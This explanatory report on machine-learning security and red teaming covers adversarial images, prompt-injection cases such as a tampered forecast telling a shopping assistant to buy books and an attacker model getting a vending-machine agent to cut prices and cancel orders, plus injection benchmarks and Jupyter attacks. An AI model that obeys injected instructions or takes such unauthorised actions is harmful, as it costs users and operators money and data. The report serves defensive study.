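Most of the change came from the score for "stop", which fell 7.6 points between steps 4 and 20 while the score for "go" rose 1.9. Lucas then targeted "eject" and got the model to output that too. This model can output any token in its vocabulary, whereas an older image classifier would have been limited to a fixed list of labels.

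An application can easily reject "eject" by accepting only "stop" and "go". That check would still let through an incorrect "go", because "go" is a valid answer. A vehicle would need another safeguard, such as a separate sensor or a controller that prevents it from entering an occupied junction. Lucas says more generally that a system's safety depends on far more than its central model, and he lists input and output checks and safety controls among the other parts.

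The experiment favored the attacker, because Lucas had the complete model and the exact question while preparing the image. He reports results for one photograph. He also tried changing only a white square in the picture, to imitate a sticker. He thinks these patches would probably fail on a real traffic light, because their position has to be exact to the pixel and changes in lighting or camera noise can spoil them. He suggests making sturdier patches by randomly moving, rotating and brightening the image during preparation, but reports no test of this. Agents that read screenshots may be easier to attack, because no camera or weather would alter the pixels of a doctored banner advertisement.

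### Similar rules from another company

Harang and Lynch work with Lucas, so their agreement with him adds little independent support. David Brauchler, who leads AI security work at NCC Group, a security consultancy, adds more. In his August 2025 Black Hat talk, *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, he says that developers can trust an LLM only as much as the least trusted input it receives. A model that has read untrusted data should therefore be unable to read or change anything sensitive.

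Brauchler gives the example of a shopping assistant that can also check the weather. Somebody tampers with the forecast, inserting an instruction to buy a hundred copies of a book. If the model that reads the forecast also controls purchases, it may place the order. Brauchler therefore uses two models. One reads the forecast, which the application shows to the user, but cannot make purchases. The other can make purchases but sees only a placeholder instead of the forecast.

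The same separation works when the trusted model needs some information from the untrusted one. If the user wants a raincoat, the untrusted model reads the reviews and passes on only a product number. A number can't contain new instructions, and the user has to confirm the purchase. A seller who writes fake reviews could still get a bad coat recommended. As in the traffic light example, the answer would have the right form but be wrong.

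Brauchler and the NVIDIA researchers also largely agree about guardrails, which are filters or additional models that check an LLM's inputs or outputs. Brauchler expects attackers to get past every guardrail eventually and uses them only as an extra layer, and Harang calls them supplementary. Lynch and Harang put more emphasis on tracking untrusted data through the system and asking for human approval when that data nears a sensitive action. They accept that some misinformation will get through and suggest citations and user education to limit the harm.

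### Do better models make this unnecessary?

This advice assumes that prompt injection will sometimes work, though models have become much better at resisting it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. On a different Gray Swan benchmark in 2026, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reported.

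Cheaper models are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this change in Claude Haiku 5.5. To automate part of the work, OpenAI trained a model to find attacks and used those attacks to make its other models more robust (*GPT-Red*, 2026). Its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests.

The remaining failures still matter to an application that reads a lot of untrusted text. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross. If real attacks succeeded at the same rate, about 29 of every 1,000 malicious documents would get through. Even a perfect score on the 129 browser scenarios would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, if the scenarios were a random sample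 of possible attacks. Real attackers choose the attacks most likely to work, so their success rate could be higher.

Attack success also depends on the number of attempts and the setting. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would almost always include a success. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that some targets are harder to attack than others, so an attacker may do better by changing targets than by repeating an attack. A good score in one setting is also weak evidence about another. According to February 2026 figures reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, they had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

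If a model gets better at resisting attacks, an application can reasonably ask users to approve fewer low-risk actions. That improvement is still a poor reason to run generated code on a shared server, where one successful attack could expose every customer and a coding error could do damage even without an attacker.

Data can still leave a sandbox through outbound connections that the operator has approved, as Underhill (2026) reported in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*. NVIDIA's guidance for coding agents makes control of outbound connections mandatory and recommends giving the sandbox only the passwords and keys that the current task requires. Lynch and Harang go further and would keep generated code away from both sensitive data and tools that use the network. A chart program can usually work under that rule if it receives only the figures it has to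 plot. An assistant that answers email has to read private messages and send replies, so it can't follow the rule, and its developers have to decide which messages it may read and when a person must approve what it sends.

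## How routine should red teaming be, and what do other practitioners say?

"Routine security testing" is a fairer summary of Lucas's position than "routine red teaming", which is not his phrase. In the 2023 framework, Pearce and Lucas call red teaming a small part of a security program. In later work, Lucas argues for making tests that take less effort routine, namely automatic checks on research code and adversarial examples during development. In January 2026, he wrote that developers should use adversarial examples in training, evaluation and benchmarking because programs can generate them.

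NVIDIA's own practice is closer to the phrase. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* describes human red teaming as a critical part of the company's decisions to release models. If a model falls short, NVIDIA postpones the release and revises the model. This fits the framework because a red team can examine every release and still do only a small share of a company's security work.

### Research code on Kaggle

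The team's main evidence for testing early comes from NVIDIA's *Analyzing the Security of Machine Learning Research Code*, which the team published in October 2023. The study covers about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks run on Kaggle between April 2020 and August 2023, many of them successive versions of the same work.

The team relied mostly on two existing tools. TruffleHog searches files for passwords and access keys and checks which ones still work. Semgrep checks code against patterns of known mistakes without running it. The team converted the notebooks to plain Python so that Semgrep could read them, then applied 162 rules. The team's own tool, lintML, runs both programs on a user's project.

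TruffleHog found over 140 different working credentials for services such as OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub, or roughly one for every 25,000 files. A single key can be enough to run up a bill or expose private data. The most common problem was unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding saved objects in a way that can run hidden code. Besides direct imports of pickle, NVIDIA counted more than 45,000 places where code loaded pickle files through pandas, joblib or NumPy. One user's notebook loaded every file in a folder this way, so malicious code in any of those files would have run. NVIDIA counted almost 5,000 imports of pickle and nine of ONNX, but these numbers aren't directly comparable because pickle can save any Python object and ONNX saves only models.

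No file imported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Counterfit, TextAttack or CleverHans, which are common libraries for attacking models or making them more resistant. The team concluded that researchers rarely test their models this way, but accepted that Kaggle's scoring gives them little reason to. However, NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition* reports that some competitors used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in the 2022 contest that Lucas helped design, which ran on Kaggle during the period of the study. They may have run it on their own computers, or the dataset may have left out their notebooks. People can also write simple attacks without these libraries, as Lucas did for his traffic light.

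The team warns that Kaggle is only one source. Competitions supply the data and reward speed and accuracy, and the code runs in temporary environments away from users' own machines. Only some of the code that Semgrep flagged is likely to be exploitable. The team found the same range of problems in over 300 highly ranked machine learning projects on GitHub, but gives no counts. It found no links to known malware and no models loaded from sources that an attacker could easily hijack.

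NVIDIA recommends keeping credentials out of code and scanning each change before it leaves the researcher's machine. It advises companies to adopt safer file formats, or at least to verify pickle files without loading them. It also suggests internal collections of approved libraries, partly because the team found misspelled imports such as `panda` and `mathplotlib`. Attackers publish malicious packages under names like these to exploit such typos.

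For adversarial examples, NVIDIA suggests adding a robustness score when comparing models and including altered inputs in the data that decides a Kaggle competition. Suppose one model correctly labels 95% of ordinary images and 40% of altered ones, while another labels 93% and 75% correctly. The first wins if only ordinary images count, but the second wins by 84% to 67.5% if the organizer averages the two scores. The organizer would need to attack each entry separately, because an image that fools one model may not fool another, and competitors could train on a fixed set of altered images.

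### The same habits since 2023

Pickle was still common in March 2025. That month, *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 16,661 popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found that about 44.9% contained a pickle model. People downloaded repositories with only pickle models more than 400 million times a month.

Since November 2024, PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, has by default used a loader that restricts pickle files to a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 repositories that offered only pickle and found that 15.4% had at least one model this loader would reject. The maintainers of flair, a language-processing library, turned the loader off so their models would still open.

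Researchers adopt a safer format more readily when a tool converts their files for them. Safetensors is a format that stores only a model's numbers. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) attributes 95.7% of the format's adoption to Hugging Face's automatic converter. But 98.7% of repositories that used the converter kept their old PyTorch files, so users could still download the riskier version.

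Credentials also keep leaking. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a report by GitGuardian, which makes tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2025. That was 34% more than in 2024, but the number of code changes grew by 43%, so the rate per change fell by about 6%. Leaked keys for AI services rose faster, by 81%, to about 1.28 million. Owners are also slow to cancel leaked credentials. Of those GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026. This supports NVIDIA's advice to scan code before publishing it, because a warning after publication helps only if somebody acts on it.

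### Checks that don't slow research down

Lucas ends his Troopers slides by asking how to secure research without slowing it down, and the team's Jupyter work partly answers that question. According to PyVideo's *Post exploitation in Jupyter Environments*, the abstract of a talk about the team's research, Jupyter attracts hackers because it combines data, code and network access. An intruder can use it to interfere with an application under development or reach other machines on the network.

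NVIDIA describes several ways attackers can exploit a Jupyter server. The server normally accepts requests only from its own machine, but a user who wants to reach it from elsewhere may open it to the whole network. An intruder can switch off the protection that stops a malicious web page from sending code to the server. With the right credentials, an intruder can also connect to a running session and change its variables. In a demonstration in his slides, Lucas stores the address of a "good" data bucket in a variable, and when he displays the variable again, it contains the address of an "evil" one. A researcher who didn't notice could train a model on the attacker's data.

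The team's checking tool, jupysec, looks for such problems with almost 100 rules. A user clicks a button in JupyterLab and gets a report with the risky line, why it is risky and a suggested fix. The tool doesn't apply the fix itself because the team expects that automatic changes would almost certainly break something. One rule flags scripts that run whenever Jupyter starts. Such a script might connect the researcher to a company's data storage or send that data to a thief, and jupysec can't distinguish between the two uses.

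Somebody therefore has to read the reports, so these checks take more work than they appear to. 2i2c reports that maintainers at the 2026 sprint Lucas organized discussed how scanners produce many false alarms until someone adjusts them to each project. Jupyter's developers also sometimes weaken protections on purpose. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) found changes that relaxed security controls so that users wouldn't have to manage certificates or connections between sites.

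A flaw from March 2025, CVE-2025-29783, shows similar mistakes in software for running finished models. vLLM, a program for serving LLMs, can use Mooncake to share its key-value cache among several machines. *CVE-2025-29783 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that this setup exposed unsafe deserialization on all network interfaces, so an attacker who could reach a machine could run code on it. *Josephtlucas*, a researcher's profile in the dbugs vulnerability database, lists the flaw under what appears to be Lucas's username, with a severity score of 9. Upgrading to vLLM 0.8.0 fixed the flaw, and operators could restrict network access until they upgraded.

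The flaw combines the most common problem in the Kaggle code with one of the Jupyter mistakes, a server that accepts connections too widely. An automatic check could flag either before release. The flaw affected only installations that used Mooncake, so a team that tested vLLM without Mooncake could have missed it. Routine tests need to cover the optional parts that customers switch on.

### Teaching people to attack models

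Tools still need people who understand the results. *What is red-teaming?*, part of the documentation for the LLM testing tool garak, warns that human expertise is expensive and good red-teamers are scarce. In 2022, NVIDIA's team saw no clear way for newcomers to learn machine learning security but thought competitions could help.

The DEF CON contest lasted a month and drew over 3,000 people from more than 70 countries to its 22 challenges. In one challenge, competitors could only send images to a classifier and read its outputs. They had to work out which images had been in its training data, and those images spelled "D3FC0N". Some tried random changes to the pixels, while others guessed that the organizers had used a standard collection of handwritten characters.

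Nobody solved a challenge called Crop2 in time. The organizers had poisoned a model that crops images, and competitors had to recreate the poisoned training example from over 800 billion possibilities. Afterward, the organizers hinted that the colors probably came from the default palette of a common charting library. This cut the possibilities to hundreds of thousands, and one competitor solved it within hours.

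The team also taught a two-day course at Black Hat USA in 2023, with more than 20 notebooks covering the framework's five model vulnerabilities and how they apply to LLMs. According to NVIDIA, most attendees were just beginning to secure machine learning. The contest and the course show demand for training, but the team offers no evidence that participants' companies later had fewer flaws.

### Four other accounts of red teaming

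Other practitioners disagree about how much red teaming people should do by hand, and whether it should cover harmful content. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI Red Team. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports on interviews with 28 people who had tried to make LLMs misbehave. Leon Derczynski, who works at NVIDIA, later wrote the 2025 practical advice with Lucas. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes attacks on Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. Will Pearce, Lucas's co-author on the framework, also co-wrote this paper. In July 2026, OpenAI explained how it built GPT-Red, its model for finding attacks.

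| Account | What they test | Who tests | When | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Models and complete products | Specialists with automated tools, plus subject experts | Ideally in repeated rounds of attack and repair | Part of red teaming, but a safety harm rather than a security one |
| Inie and colleagues, with NVIDIA's later definition | LLMs; NVIDIA adds the systems around them | People, mostly by hand | At any time for hobbyists; before release at NVIDIA | A separate branch of red teaming at NVIDIA |
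| Mulla and colleagues | Practice chatbots that guard secrets | Anyone who joins, by hand or with a script | At any time on the practice site | Not scored; players win by extracting a hidden string |
| OpenAI | Models and agents that read hostile text | GPT-Red, alongside staff and outside testers | During training and before wide release | Not the focus; GPT-Red mostly tries prompt injection |

Microsoft's team agrees with Lucas that testers should examine the whole system. In one operation, it found a video application using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media tool. An attacker could upload a malicious video file and gain access to internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network without changing the AI model.

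The two teams put different weight on adversarial examples. Lucas's traffic-light attack used gradients, calculations of how each pixel affects the model's answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that real attackers rarely use gradients, which take a lot of computation and usually require access to the complete model. They cite a study of 100 suspected attempts to fool a detector of fake web pages, in which attackers used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching logos. In Microsoft's tests, one model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image.

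This is a good reason to try simple attacks first, but Lucas's method is still useful. Developers can calculate gradients for their own models with little compute, and so can anyone who downloads an open model. Gradient attacks can reveal weaknesses that a few manual attempts would miss. A company with little time should probably begin with the tricks its attackers already use.

### By hand or by machine?

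Inie and colleagues describe LLM red teaming as manual, limit-seeking and non-malicious work by a community whose members borrow one another's ideas. They say it requires an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to experiment without knowing why something works. They held their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and recruited people who discussed their attacks openly online. They chose to study manual work, though they knew automated attacks existed. Their study therefore explains how people attack models by hand, but it can't show that manual attacks work better than automated ones.

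NVIDIA gives a stronger argument for human testers. A developer can train a model to resist every prompt in a public test, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the model is secure. People can follow a hunch, notice when an attack is close to working and try something new. NVIDIA then adds the successful attacks to its automated tool, garak, which repeats them on other models and tests for more than 120 kinds of weakness.

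Dreadnode's figures support more automation. Over 400 days, 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Mulla and colleagues count each person's work on each challenge as one case. People solved 69.5% of cases when they used some automation and 47.6% when they worked only by hand. In one challenge, a chatbot had to hide a database table called "concessions". A script failed 613 times before asking for "confessions", and the chatbot refused the request but printed the secret.

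People chose their own methods, so the comparison isn't a fair experiment. Those who could write a script may have been more skilled or more determined, and automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts against 8 for manual ones. People also had more reason to automate the harder challenges. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, though only a few people used automation on some of those 25. More than half of the automated cases also included manual sessions. The authors recommend having people choose the strategy and software try the variations.

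OpenAI has automated more of the search for attacks. It trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find different attacks. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of indirect prompt injection scenarios that it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

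GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. An early version discovered a new class of attack, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", and this weakens the case for relying on people to find new attacks. The attack's success rate reached at least 95% on GPT-5.1 but was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

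GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but GPT-Red helped train the model, and a different attacker might succeed more often. OpenAI still uses human and outside testers. People also have to write down what GPT-Red may control and what counts as success, which is much of threat modeling.

Human judgment is harder to replace when testers look for harmful content, because an automated tester can easily check whether an agent canceled an order but can't as easily judge whether a chatbot's reply could hurt someone in distress. Microsoft's team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. Microsoft also tests what happens to ordinary users who aren't trying to break anything.

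Pearce and Lucas included harm and abuse among their four kinds of assessment, partly so that security testers would think about it. In its later definition, the AI Red Team divides the work by expertise. People with a security background judge attacks on data and systems, while ethics or legal specialists help judge harmful content. The same prompt can matter to both groups. If a jailbreak produces an insult, the content specialists should assess it, but if it makes an agent send away a customer's file, the security team has to find out why the agent could reach that file.
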